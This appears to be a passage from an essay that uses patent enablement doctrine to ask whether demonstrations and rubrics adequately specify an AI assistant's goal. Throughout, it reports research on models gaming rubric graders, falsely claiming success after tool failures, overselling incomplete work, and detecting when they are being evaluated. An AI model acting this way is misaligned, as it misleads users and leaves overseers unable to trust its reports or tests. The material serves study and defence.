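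The panel scored the replies without the rubrics, rating several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's replies were almost three times as long.

The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. A doctor can list the main points an answer about chest pain should cover, but no one can list every false or irrelevant statement it might contain. A model can therefore gain credit by adding material, and it loses little if some of it is wrong. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the problem went away.

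The judging "without rubrics" also reflected choices about what to value. The panel was instructed to score conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate reply. A patient who wanted every possibility mentioned might weigh these qualities differently, but few patients would want the drop in factual correctness, which the rubrics did little to discourage.

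A developer writing a rubric for honest reporting could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the rubric gives credit for naming each unfinished file, giving a reason and suggesting a next step. A model could score well by adding a plausible reason for every failure, including failures it didn't understand. A criterion against unsupported reasons would help only if the grader could tell which reasons the record supported. Otherwise, training would favor reasons the grader accepts, much as a human labeler's marks can teach a model to seek approval.

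### Stopping early, hiding criteria and attacking the rubric

The selection example suggests stopping training before the deceptive replies spread, but the training score doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that requires no stronger grader. They have the model write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely the model is to write those replies with and without the rubric. The difference between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal can show when training has stopped helping, but it can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric.

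In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric harder to exploit by randomly hiding some of its criteria at each training step, usually 30% or 50%, and scoring all the replies to a question on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time, while a reply that is good in many ways still scores well. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked progress on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token.

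In the ordinary medical run with the largest model, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Hiding half of the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The largest gain in medicine was 3.0 points, which occurred with a model half the size.

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the largest model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak in ordinary training and 16.4 points with half of the criteria hidden. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could use the stronger model to decide when to stop training would get much of the same benefit. In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than ordinary training. Hiding similar criteria together worked better than hiding them independently,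 since a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick, but neither method adds a criterion that the rubric is missing.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looked for missing criteria before training began. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric written by a language model and repeats two steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes a reply that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
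2. Another model revises the rubric so that the defective reply loses credit, and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the reply names Paris. The attacker could write that Paris is the capital of France, a country in Asia. This reply passes, so the repair is to add a check on France's location.

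The researchers tested the rubrics by using them to choose the better of two replies. Across nine sets of comparisons, RubricArmor's rubrics had an average accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote without any refinement. Most of the improvement over the unrefined rubrics depended on the attacker writing a complete defective reply. When the attacker only described possible defects, accuracy rose to just 71.7%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from longer checklists.

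Training on the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures. The advantage remained when the measures adjusted for length and style, so longer replies alone do not explain it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking because, unlike Mahmoud and colleagues, they did not measure how much undeserved credit the models earned during training. The repaired rubrics still failed to favor the better reply in almost a quarter of comparisons, and a model in training may find defects that the attacker missed.

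### When a test is enough

A test is complete for a goal if a behavior passes exactly when it meets the goal. A search then has no false passes to find, so the argument that relies on easy search works. Some of the best examples are in mathematics, where a program called a proof checker checks every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. A model can submit a million invalid proofs to a sound checker without getting one accepted, although someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove.

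Mahmoud and colleagues note that reinforcement learning has worked very well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the final answer or run a set of tests. These checks are complete only for narrow goals. Checking the final answer is enough if the developer wants only correct answers, but a model may reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Tests show only that a program works on the tested inputs, and models have learned to cheat on programming tasks by exploiting what the tests don't check.

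Even a complete test helps only if the learner can find something that passes. A computer can easily check whether two 300-digit numbers multiply to give a third, but finding them by trying pairs one by one would take far too long. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, if all 16 of a model's replies to a question fail, their scores give it nothing to learn from. A few demonstrations can help by giving the model a starting point close to a passing reply.

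It also helps if the developer can run the test after training. The rubrics in these experiments applied to individual training questions, so nobody could use them to check the model's answers to new ones, whereas a proof checker works on every new proof. If the developer lets only passing outputs reach the user, a model that generalizes badly will give the user fewer answers, but no wrong ones.

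A program can partly check whether an assistant reports its work honestly. If the assistant was asked to update fifteen files, the program can compare the files listed in the report with a record of the files that actually changed, and return the report to the assistant if the two don't match. This works for file types and requests that never appeared in training. But a changed file may still contain the wrong change, and the record may not show why an update failed. To check those parts of the report, the developer still needs a grader that can recognize a convincing but false explanation.

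## Judging a set of demonstrations by the patent factors

Even with a good grader, a developer has to decide whether the demonstrations are good enough. US patent examiners make a similar decision when an inventor claims a class but discloses only a few members. They weigh eight factors from *In re Wands* (1988), a Federal Circuit decision about a test for hepatitis B.

### Nine antibodies out of 143

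The test used antibodies that attach to a protein on the surface of the virus. Most such tests used a common type of antibody called IgG. Scientists had avoided another type, IgM, partly because it tends to clump, but Jack Wands and two co-inventors found that it worked unexpectedly well. They claimed tests using any IgM antibody that is made from a single line of cells and binds to the protein with at least a certain strength.

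To make such antibodies, scientists inject mice with the viral protein, fuse the mice's antibody-producing cells with tumor cells, and screen the resulting cell lines. Wands's team tried ten fusions. The first four failed, which the team blamed on inexperience. The other six produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound strongly in a quick test. The team analyzed nine of these further and froze the rest. Of the nine, four met the claim, three were IgG, and the team never measured the exact binding strength of the other two.

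The patent office counted four successes out of 143, or 2.8%, and refused the claims because the method looked unreliable. Wands counted four out of nine, or 44%. The Federal Circuit agreed with Wands, since on the patent office's approach an inventor who saved more untested cell lines would seem to have a less reliable method. It also treated a whole attempt, from injecting the mice to screening the antibodies, as one experiment, and the team had succeeded in all three attempts that it completed. Even a success rate of 2.8% would not have decided the case, because the court recognized no numerical cutoff. (The rate in *Baxalta*, where the patent failed, was 1.6%.)

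Judge Pauline Newman dissented in part. Nobody had shown that the nine antibodies were a random sample, and Newman thought four successes were too few to support a claim to the whole class. Wands had argued, correctly, that the team was very unlikely to have picked the only four good ones by luck. If only four of the 143 had qualified, a random choice of nine would include all four about once in 130,000 tries. Newman replied that this did not show how far the results extended to the rest of the class, which was the point Wands had to prove. Even if the nine were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 14% to 79%.

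The Supreme Court did not mention the *Wands* factors in *Amgen*, which left some doubt about whether they still applied. In its *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), the USPTO told examiners to keep using them in every field of technology. The guidelines rely partly on *Baxalta*, where the Federal Circuit saw no meaningful difference between the "undue" experimentation of *Wands* and the "unreasonable" experimentation of *Amgen*.

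### An invented case

Suppose a gas and electricity company wants its assistant to tell customers whenever it has not done what they asked. The assistant's developer has written 200 demonstrations and a 12-item rubric, and thinks four features of a situation could affect whether the assistant admits a failure.

| Feature | Possible values | Values in the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Refund, tariff change, address change, engineer visit, message to staff | The first three |
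| Cause of failure | The system returns an error; company rules forbid the action; the system reports success but changes nothing; the assistant does only part of the job | The first two |
| Chance that the customer notices | At once, within weeks, probably never | All three |
| Pressure to please | None; the customer insists on hearing "yes" | None |

These features give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 kinds of situation. The demonstrations fall in 3 × 2 × 3 × 1 = 18 of them, or 15%.

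Such combinations multiply quickly in patents too. The USPTO guidelines describe *In re Starrett* (2023), in which an applicant claimed a way of storing "augmented telepathic data". The claim contained 47 "or" clauses, so it potentially covered more than 140 trillion versions (about 2⁴⁷). The Federal Circuit upheld the claim's rejection.

The table gives a counterpart for each factor and says whether it counts for or against the adequacy of the 200 demonstrations.

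| *Wands* factor | Counterpart for the assistant | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of experimentation needed | Testing and retraining still to do | Against, but weakly |
| Direction or guidance | The stated goal and the rubric | Mixed |
| Working examples | The 200 demonstrations | Against |
| Nature of the invention | What the goal requires the assistant to do | Mixed |
| State of the prior art | What the model has already learned, and what researchers already know | For |
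| Skill of people in the field | What the assistant can already do | For |
| Predictability of the field | Whether behavior in one kind of situation indicates behavior in another | Against |
| Breadth of the claim | The 120 kinds of situation | Against |

The assistant's skill counts in favor of the demonstrations because any current model can write "I could not book the engineer." The prior art also counts in their favor. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open models on requests they had no tools to carry out, such as setting a reminder. In 41.2% of responses, the models openly said they could not do it, which means they had already learned this kind of reply. But 45.9% of responses failed, mostly by promising something the model could not deliver, and 8.7% of all responses claimed an action that had never happened. The demonstrations therefore mainly have to make the assistant give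 this kind of reply reliably.

The nature of the goal is a mixed factor because the assistant can admit only the failures it notices, and it may miss one if the company's system reports success but changes nothing.

The same problem weakens the guidance. The goal is clear, but under the rubric the grader compares each reply with the system's log, so training will reward a reply that falsely reports "done" whenever the log wrongly records a success. That cause of failure accounts for a quarter of the 120 kinds.

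The demonstrations provide plenty of working examples for the 18 kinds they cover, about 11 for each. But like AbbVie's 300 antibodies, they come from a narrow part of the class. They leave out two types of request, two causes of failure, and every situation in which the customer applies pressure. How much these gaps matter depends mostly on predictability.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that the cause of a tool failure can greatly affect whether a model reports it honestly. They had a model look up values, such as an account balance, with a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool reported an error, the model reported the failure honestly in all 172 cases under their main prompt. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of the value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. Nearly all the dishonest responses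 in the study presented an invented or unusable value as the answer. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is fairly old, so the exact rates may not apply to the company's assistant. But a developer who had tested that model only on error messages would have concluded that it always reported failures honestly.

Pressure to please also seems to matter. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. Among the first three models they tested, false claims of success were close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent, but reached 85% when the request forced the model to choose between set answers. The tasks also differed between these types of request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pressure. Still, all 200 of the company's demonstrations resemble the neutral requests.

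The breadth of the goal makes this unpredictability more serious, because "whenever" covers all 120 kinds.

The quantity of testing counts only weakly against the demonstrations. The developer could easily run 1,020 conversations, ten in each of the other 102 kinds. But each failure could require more demonstrations, more training and another round of tests, and the new training might change the assistant's behavior elsewhere. Even routine work can be too much. In *Halliburton Energy Services Inc v Smith International (North Sea) Ltd & Ors* (2006), a case about drill bits, the patent owner argued that a patent could require 20 years of work from its reader if the work was routine. England's Court of Appeal rejected this argument, holding that a patent may not set its reader a "gigantic project".

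Overall, the demonstrations do not adequately specify the goal for all 120 kinds of situation, because they leave out silent failures and pressure, where researchers have found large differences. This judgment rests on that omission, not on the count of four findings against and two in favor. If the demonstrations had left out only engineer visits and messages to staff, the opposite judgment would have been reasonable, because nothing here suggests that honesty about refunds fails to carry over to engineer visits. For the 18 kinds they do cover, the demonstrations may well be adequate, and the developer can check this by testing.

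### What 300 successful trials would show

The developer can replace the company's systems with simulated ones designed to fail, much as Sethi and colleagues did. The developer then knows what the assistant has not done and can check every reply against it. Suppose the developer draws 300 conversations at random from those in which something is left undone, and the assistant admits it every time.

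If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.0099. At 95% confidence, the trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. (The earlier sample bound gives the same answer when there is only one rule to check.) A rate just under 1% is still possible, and would mean nearly 10,000 false or misleading replies in a million such conversations. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

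Like the sample bound, this result applies only to the mix of situations sampled, so 300 trials from the 18 kinds in the demonstrations would provide no evidence about the other 102. Drawing the trials from everything customers ask would be better, but 300 random trials have about a 74% chance of missing a kind that makes up one conversation in a thousand. The assistant could hide every failure in those conversations and still pass. The factors help because a developer who applies them would test silent failures and pressure separately.

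An assistant may also behave differently in a trial because it detects that it is being tested. The news site Transformer reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can detect when it is being evaluated, and that it mentioned this in its reasoning much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of the model somewhat useless. Such a model might easily detect that a billing system is simulated.

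### A rule about monopolies

One reason to doubt that the factors apply to AI is that enablement partly serves a policy about monopolies. Nard argues in *Patent Law's Purposeful Ambiguity* that "undue" is vague on purpose. If the law allowed no experimentation, challengers could defeat a patent over the smallest gap in its instructions. The vague standard lets courts reward early inventors while leaving room for later ones. A court that calls experimentation undue may therefore be partly deciding how large a monopoly the inventor deserves. That question has nothing to do with whether an assistant that is honest about refunds will be honest about engineer visits.

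The best reply is that policy affects the threshold courts set much more than it affects the factors themselves. The eight factors concern the examples, the reader, the field and the size of the class, all of which also bear on whether a model will generalize. None concerns competition or incentives. Breadth matters in patents partly because a broader claim takes more from the public, whereas it matters for the assistant because each additional kind of situation is one more to which the training may not carry over.

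This reply seems right, but it means that a developer can use the patent factors to examine a set of demonstrations without being able to rely on the courts' conclusions. For example, the fact that four antibodies were enough in *Wands* is no reason to think that four demonstrations, or 200, are enough for an assistant.

### A reader who wants to succeed

Patent law also assumes a cooperative reader. The English decision in *Mentor Corporation v Hollister Incorporated* (1993) describes this reader as having "a will to make the instructions work", and the EPO's *General principles* (2019) requires "a mind willing to understand, not a mind desirous of misunderstanding". A patent can therefore have gaps and even errors. WIPO's *UK Practice Regarding Sufficiency of Disclosure* (2022) explains that a worked example may contain an obvious mistake if the skilled person would spot and correct it.

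If three of the 200 demonstrations wrongly tell the customer that a refund has gone through, a cooperative human reader would probably recognize them as slips, but imitation training makes those three replies more likely along with the other 197.

Rewards can also lead a model away from the goal. Smyth and colleagues cite research by Højmark and colleagues (2026) suggesting that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward. They also cite Greenblatt (2026), who describes agents that oversell incomplete work because they optimize for "apparent success". Zhu and colleagues found that, across all six models, 22.8% of responses to an ordinary prompt claimed a success that had not happened. Ignorance doesn't easily explain these claims, since the tool's failure was visible to the models.

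A defender of the factors could answer that the *Wands* list is open-ended, as the USPTO guidelines confirm, so a developer can add a ninth factor for whether the assistant does what it can even when another reply would score higher or please more. The evidence is more encouraging than the 22.8% figure. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action), false claims of success fell to 0.8% and useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%. Similarly, when Sethi and colleagues required a line stating whether the lookup had succeeded or failed, dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

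If these models had been determined to deceive the user, a form would probably not have stopped them, so much of the misreporting may have happened because the prompt called for an answer without providing an obvious way to report failure. Every tool in both studies failed, so neither result shows how often the forms would lead a model to report failure when the tool had worked.

The ninth factor therefore repairs the standard for a model whose cooperation a developer can measure, but not for one that cooperates only when it recognizes a test.

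### Judging before anything has gone wrong

In *Amgen*, *AbbVie* and *Seagen*, the court had a rival's drug to examine. In *AbbVie*, that drug was Stelara, and it showed what sort of antibody AbbVie's examples had missed. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant has no such product to examine, and may not think of the situation that will cause trouble.

But *Wands* involved no disputed product. The patent office had refused an application, as it did in *Starrett*, and the court had to decide from the disclosure and the inventors' own results, as examiners do every day. In Britain, according to WIPO, the question for claims to a class is whether one can reasonably predict that the invention will work for substantially everything in the claim. So the factors suit advance judgments quite well, and an examiner has less opportunity for hindsight than a court that has already seen the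 rival's drug.

The remaining difference is what happens after a mistake. If an examiner wrongly grants a patent, a court can review it when the owner sues somebody. A wrongly approved assistant starts misleading customers on its first day, and they may never discover the failures that matter most. A developer can get part of the benefit that a disputed product gives a court by asking someone who has not seen the demonstrations to find a request as different from them as Stelara was from AbbVie's antibodies. That person might think of a customer who asks to cancel a dead relative's contract, which is not among the five listed request types.

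### When some members fail

Patent law allows a claim to cover some things that don't work. *Atlas Powder Company v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Company* (1984) concerned mining explosives made by mixing a salt solution, fuel and trapped air into a stable emulsion. The patent listed many salts, fuels and emulsifiers (chemicals that keep oil and water mixed), which could be combined in thousands of ways. Du Pont argued that readers would have to find out which combinations worked. It also pointed out that Atlas had recorded 40% of about 300 experiments as failures.

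The Federal Circuit upheld the patent. Many of the "failures" were explosives that were only less than ideal, and a chemist would know how to improve them. Chemists could also use Bancroft's rule, a basic principle of their field, to choose a suitable emulsifier. The court held that a claim doesn't have to exclude every combination that fails, but that it might be invalid if so many failed that a chemist had to experiment unduly to find one that worked.

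A similar tolerance could be disastrous for the gas company. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is with a customer who may have a carbon monoxide leak and wants an engineer, and the assistant falsely tells 1% of these customers that a visit is booked. In a million conversations, one customer would wait at home for an engineer who isn't coming. That customer could die, and the failure would barely affect the assistant's overall error rate.

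False reports can also hide other problems. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

The best reply is that a developer should apply the court's reasoning in *Atlas Powder*, which tolerated failures because a chemist could avoid many bad combinations by using a known rule and could test a mixture before relying on it. The equivalent for the assistant is a failure that someone catches before it does harm. If the assistant says it has changed a customer's tariff and the customer's screen still shows the old one, the customer can ask again. A customer with a leak may not find out about a failure in time. The developer can therefore accept a failure rate of perhaps 1% in situations where someone is likely to catch the failure before it does harm,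 and demand a far lower rate in others.

This preserves the patent rule's logic but makes the standard much harder to meet where it matters most. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million for reports of leaks, at 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million random trials with such reports and no failures.

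## Narrowing the goal or asking for more examples

If demonstrations don't adequately specify a goal, a developer can collect more demonstrations or narrow the goal to the situations already covered. US patent law has a similar way of narrowing claims. When a claim describes part of an invention only by what it does, courts can read that part as covering only what the inventor disclosed and close substitutes.

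### Counting echoes in an oil well

To pump oil efficiently, an operator needs to know how far down the oil is. In the 1920s engineers began measuring the depth by sending a burst of gas down the well and timing the echo. Their measurements were wrong because they assumed that sound travels at about 1,100 feet per second in a well, as it does in open air.

Cranford Walker noticed that the pipe in a well usually consists of equal sections joined by collars, and that each collar returns its own echo. Suppose an operator counts 100 collars, 30 feet apart, down to a large projection on the pipe, which puts the projection 3,000 feet down. If its echo takes 6 seconds and the oil's takes 8, the operator can calculate that the oil is 4,000 feet down without knowing the speed of sound.

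Walker made the collar echoes easier to count by adding a short tube that amplified them and filtered out other echoes. Some of Walker's patent claims described this tube, while others covered any "means" for tuning the receiver to the collar echoes. Halliburton used an electric filter instead of a tube, so Walker sued under the broader claims. The U.S. Supreme Court held those claims invalid in *Halliburton Oil Well Cementing Company v. Walker et al* (1946). Justice Black objected that they described the crucial part of the invention only by what it would do, so they covered every device for picking out the echoes, including devices nobody had invented yet. The claims to the tube itself were not in dispute, so Walker kept those narrower claims, as Morse kept his after losing the eighth telegraph claim.

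Black also explained how far a claim to the tube would have reached. Halliburton could have escaped it by showing any one of three things about the filter:

- It did a substantially different job from the tube.
- Nobody knew, at the date of the patent, that it was a proper substitute.
- Somebody invented it after that date.

An inventor, Black reasoned, should not get more protection by leaving out the description than by giving it.

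### What "means for" covers

Patent lawyers took their complaints about *Halliburton* to Congress, which reached a compromise in 1952. Under what is now section 112(f), an inventor may claim one part of a combination as a "means" for performing a function. Courts must then read that part as covering the structure the disclosure describes for the function, "and equivalents thereof". *Software Patents and the Return of Functional Claiming* (Lemley, 2013) gives the example of "means for processing data". Read literally, the phrase covers a calculator, an abacus, and pencil and paper. If the disclosure describes only an iPad, section 112(f) limits the phrase to iPads and their equivalents.

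Lemley argues that software patentees avoided this limit by changing the wording of their claims. An inventor who claimed "means for calculating an alarm limit" got only the disclosed method of calculating it, while one who claimed "a computer programmed to calculate an alarm limit" got every method, because courts accepted the computer as the structure. Lemley considered this a claim to "the goal itself". No drug company could claim "an arrangement of atoms that cures cancer", but Lemley estimated that tens or even hundreds of thousands of software patents took a similar form. Lemley proposed limiting each one to the algorithm it disclosed and equivalent algorithms.

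The Federal Circuit moved some way toward this in *Richard Williamson v. Citrix Online, LLC* (2015). The patent, for online classrooms, claimed a "distributed learning control module", which McDermott's *What Was Old Is New Again for Means + Function Claim Elements* says received and relayed communications between presenters and their audience. The claim did not use the word "means", which under earlier decisions created a strong presumption that section 112(f) did not apply. The full court abandoned the strong presumption. According to Finnegan's *A Change in What “Means” Means*, judges now ask whether skilled readers understand the claim's words as the name of a structure.

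"Module" failed that test. Ropes & Gray's *Federal Circuit En Banc Decision in Williamson v. Citrix Overrules Long Line* (2015) reports that the court treated it as another word for "means", found no corresponding structure in the patent, and held the claims invalid. So narrowing works only if the inventor has disclosed something to narrow the claim to. Similarly, a developer who has written only "be helpful" has given nothing to narrow the goal to.

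Collins (2013), in *Patent Law's Functionality Malfunction and the Problem of Overbroad, Functional Software Patents*, doubts that algorithms can limit functional claims the way Lemley proposes. A mousetrap's springs and wires are different in kind from its function of catching mice, but each step of an algorithm is itself a function that a programmer could carry out in many ways. Suppose an inventor claims software that detects fraud, and a court limits the claim to the three steps the patent discloses. A more modest inventor might have claimed only those three steps from the start. Under the same rule, the court would limit that claim to the smaller steps within each one, so the modest inventor would end up with a narrower claim. The court has to stop at some level of detail, and Collins argues that the choice is one of policy, because nothing about the software settles it.

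Descriptions of an assistant's behavior have no natural level of detail either. "Tell the user what you have not done" could become "name the file you did not update", then "name it in the first sentence", then "give its full path in the first sentence". A developer who narrows the goal to what the demonstrations show has to choose one of these levels, even though all of them may fit every demonstration.

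### A fifth salt

A narrow claim is easy for rivals to avoid. Lemley reports that patent lawyers had largely stopped relying on "means for" claims for this reason, and cites a count in which their share fell from 24% in 2001 to 7% in 2013.

The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the predecessor of the Federal Circuit, faced this problem in *Application of Charles T. Fuetterer* (1963). Fuetterer had invented a rubber for tires that grip wet and icy roads. It contained carbohydrate or protein, along with an inorganic salt. As the tire wore down, these materials entered the film of water on the road, where the salt kept the carbohydrate or protein suspended, which made the water less slippery. Fuetterer named four suitable salts but claimed the use of any inorganic salt that could do this. The patent office objected that there were thousands of inorganic salts and that many would not work.

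The court reversed the patent office. Judge Rich wrote that Fuetterer had invented a combination of materials, not a kind of salt, and did not have to find out which other salts would work. If the claim covered only the four salts he named, a rival could avoid it "merely by using some inorganic salt not named". Rich also noted that the patent office had never challenged the disclosure as inadequate, so the court did not have to decide whether naming four salts was enough to teach the rest.

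Two of the five judges dissented, and a third agreed only with the result. Chief Judge Worley, in dissent, noted that the four salts came from a narrow chemical group and that Fuetterer had not said what property made them work. A reader therefore had no principle for deciding whether a fifth salt was equivalent. A salt might also hold the mixture in suspension in a test tube but fail in icy water under a rolling tire.

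Rich's answer is good for deciding whether a rival should profit from a trivial substitution, but it doesn't help a tire maker who has run out of the four salts and wants to know what else to use. An AI system that gets an unfamiliar request is in the tire maker's position, so Worley's objection matters more for it.

### Acting only near the examples

The closest equivalent of section 112(f) for an AI system is a rule to act only when a situation is near enough to one of its demonstrations. Otherwise it should abstain (decline to act) or defer (hand the decision to a person). This rule can prevent a great deal of harm, but the developer has to define "near".

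One simple definition counts the features on which two situations differ. In the earlier warning example, ten yes-or-no features describe each of 1,024 situations. Suppose the developer labels 26 situations drawn at random, and the assistant acts only if the new situation differs from at least one labeled situation in no more than a set number of features.

| Features that may differ | Average share of situations in which the assistant acts |
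|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 3 | 99% |

Raising the limit from one feature to three turns an assistant that usually abstains into one that almost never does. The 26 labels don't show which limit is right.

No limit of this kind would work well anyway. The earlier rule depends on only three of the ten features, so two situations can differ in all seven of the others and still need the same answer, while two that differ only in whether a file went unread can need opposite answers. A better measure of distance would ignore the seven irrelevant features, but a developer who could write that measure would already know most of the rule. Deciding that two situations are equivalent therefore requires a standard from outside the examples, such as the developer's reason for the rule or what the model learned in pretraining. If that standard is wrong, the assistant will act confidently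 in situations where it shouldn't.

The assistant must also be able to tell when a case is unfamiliar. The gas company's assistant could hand every request for an engineer visit to a colleague, because it can recognize such a request before it acts. But it may not notice silent failures, so it couldn't reliably hand those over.

Abstaining also has a downside for users. With a limit of one feature, the assistant in the table would turn away about three quarters of situations, including many that differ only trivially from a demonstration. A court that narrows a patent gives rivals the freedom that the owner loses, but a developer who narrows an assistant's job just leaves the user with less help and somebody else with the rest of the work.

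Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a company spends $5 in staff time on each request the assistant hands over and loses $200 on average from each false report. Handing over is then cheaper whenever the chance of a false report is above 2.5%. For a suspected gas leak, the threshold would be far lower. But the assistant must estimate that chance, and it has the least evidence for doing so in the unfamiliar situations where it has to decide.

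A developer should also avoid judging such an assistant by its error rate alone. An assistant that hands over every request makes no false reports about its work, so the error rate means little without the share of requests the assistant handles.

### Judging when the examples are enough

Unlike a patent applicant, a learner can ask for more demonstrations later. To know when to ask, it has to judge whether the ones it has are enough. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) describes a way for a robot to make that judgment.

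As many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning keeps a whole range of them, each with a probability. The robot's test has five steps:

1. Assume that the reward for a situation is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the goal and type of ground. Each possible set of weights is a hypothesis about what the demonstrator wants.
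2. Work out how well each hypothesis explains the demonstrations. The demonstrator need not be perfect. The model assumes that they choose action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward that can follow from a, and β measures how reliably they choose well.
3. Draw a large sample of hypotheses, with the more probable ones appearing more often, and choose the behavior that is best under the most probable one.
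4. For each sampled hypothesis, calculate how much that behavior would lose if the hypothesis were true. This loss, called regret, is 0 for the best possible behavior and 1 for behavior no better than choosing at random.
5. Find the level of regret that 95% of the sampled hypotheses do not exceed. If it is below a limit that the user has set, stop. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

In the last step, the robot adds a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 sampled hypotheses ordered from lowest to highest regret, it uses roughly the 960th instead of the 950th.

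The test can find the ambiguity in the earlier server example. Suppose the learner considers the two reward functions equally likely (1 point for every request, or 3 for a success and −1 for a failure) and plans to keep sending requests on a server where every request fails. If the first function is right, the learner has no regret. If the second is right, it loses 1 point per request, while doing nothing would lose none. That is twice the average loss from choosing at random, so its regret is 2. The learner gives the second function a probability of one half, so it should ask for more demonstrations. But if it runs the test only on the original server, where half of the requests succeed, its regret is 0 under both functions and it will conclude that it has enough. The test therefore needs a description of the situations in which the learner will work.

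The method needed very few demonstrations in simulations. In a small grid world, the limit on regret fell close to zero within five or six. An older formula, which doesn't use the learner's beliefs in this way, would have required about 180,000 demonstrations to guarantee a regret of 0.3. Trinh and colleagues compared their test with two simpler rules. A robot that stopped once its behavior had stayed the same for several demonstrations was often wrong, because those demonstrations might have repeated the same information. A robot that set aside some demonstrations to check itself was about as accurate as one using the new test, but it needed more demonstrations.

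Eleven people then taught simulated robots in the grid world and in a driving game. In the grid world, the new method stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the possible positions, compared with 45% and 64% for the simpler rules. Participants also rated its final behavior slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 14% of their demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving game were mistakes, which makes the result more useful because real teachers also make mistakes.

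### Asking about a particular feature

A robot that only asks for "another demonstration" may get one that repeats information it already has. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, a method in which the robot names the feature it is unsure about.

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by demonstrating the task. They keep the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. This could be because they don't care about the laptop or because they were too busy watching the cup, and the demonstrations fit both explanations.

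The robot starts with a list of features that might matter. In one simulation, a language model reduced a list of eight to the four that most people would care about, dropping items such as the distance from a fork. The robot then measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either care about the feature or ignore it. From this it works out which set of neglected features best explains the pattern. With four features there are 16 possible sets. If distance to the laptop seems to have been neglected, the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

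The robot uses the original demonstrations to learn about the features the person was already attending to, and the new ones to learn about the laptop. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally worked better than asking about features at random.

Merker and colleagues also tested the questions with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's movements, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best available. Quality rose by 0.021 when people heard which feature it was, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

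That is a small gain, and it depended on how the robot used the answers. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, the result fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. People who heard that the robot was unsure about the laptop seemed to take less care with everything else, so a robot that interpreted their new demonstrations literally could infer that everything else mattered less. Much of the benefit of asking therefore came from linking the answer to the feature the robot had asked about. When the researchers applied the same special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant.

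The questions did not noticeably reduce the effort of teaching, and people did not clearly prefer them. Five participants liked hearing the uncertain feature best, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers chose which feature the robot named in this study, so it was always the right one. The study therefore tested whether people can answer such a question, and only the simulations tested whether a robot can find the right question.

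Ambiguity may be hardest to find when the demonstrations are too uniform. The method looks for features that vary, but in the CoinRun experiments the coin was always at the far right during training. Every successful run ended near both the coin and the end of the level, so neither distance would have varied much. The method would probably have treated both as important to the demonstrator, and would not have generated a question about which one mattered. The test by Trinh and colleagues could find this ambiguity, but only if someone had told the learner that the coin might be elsewhere.

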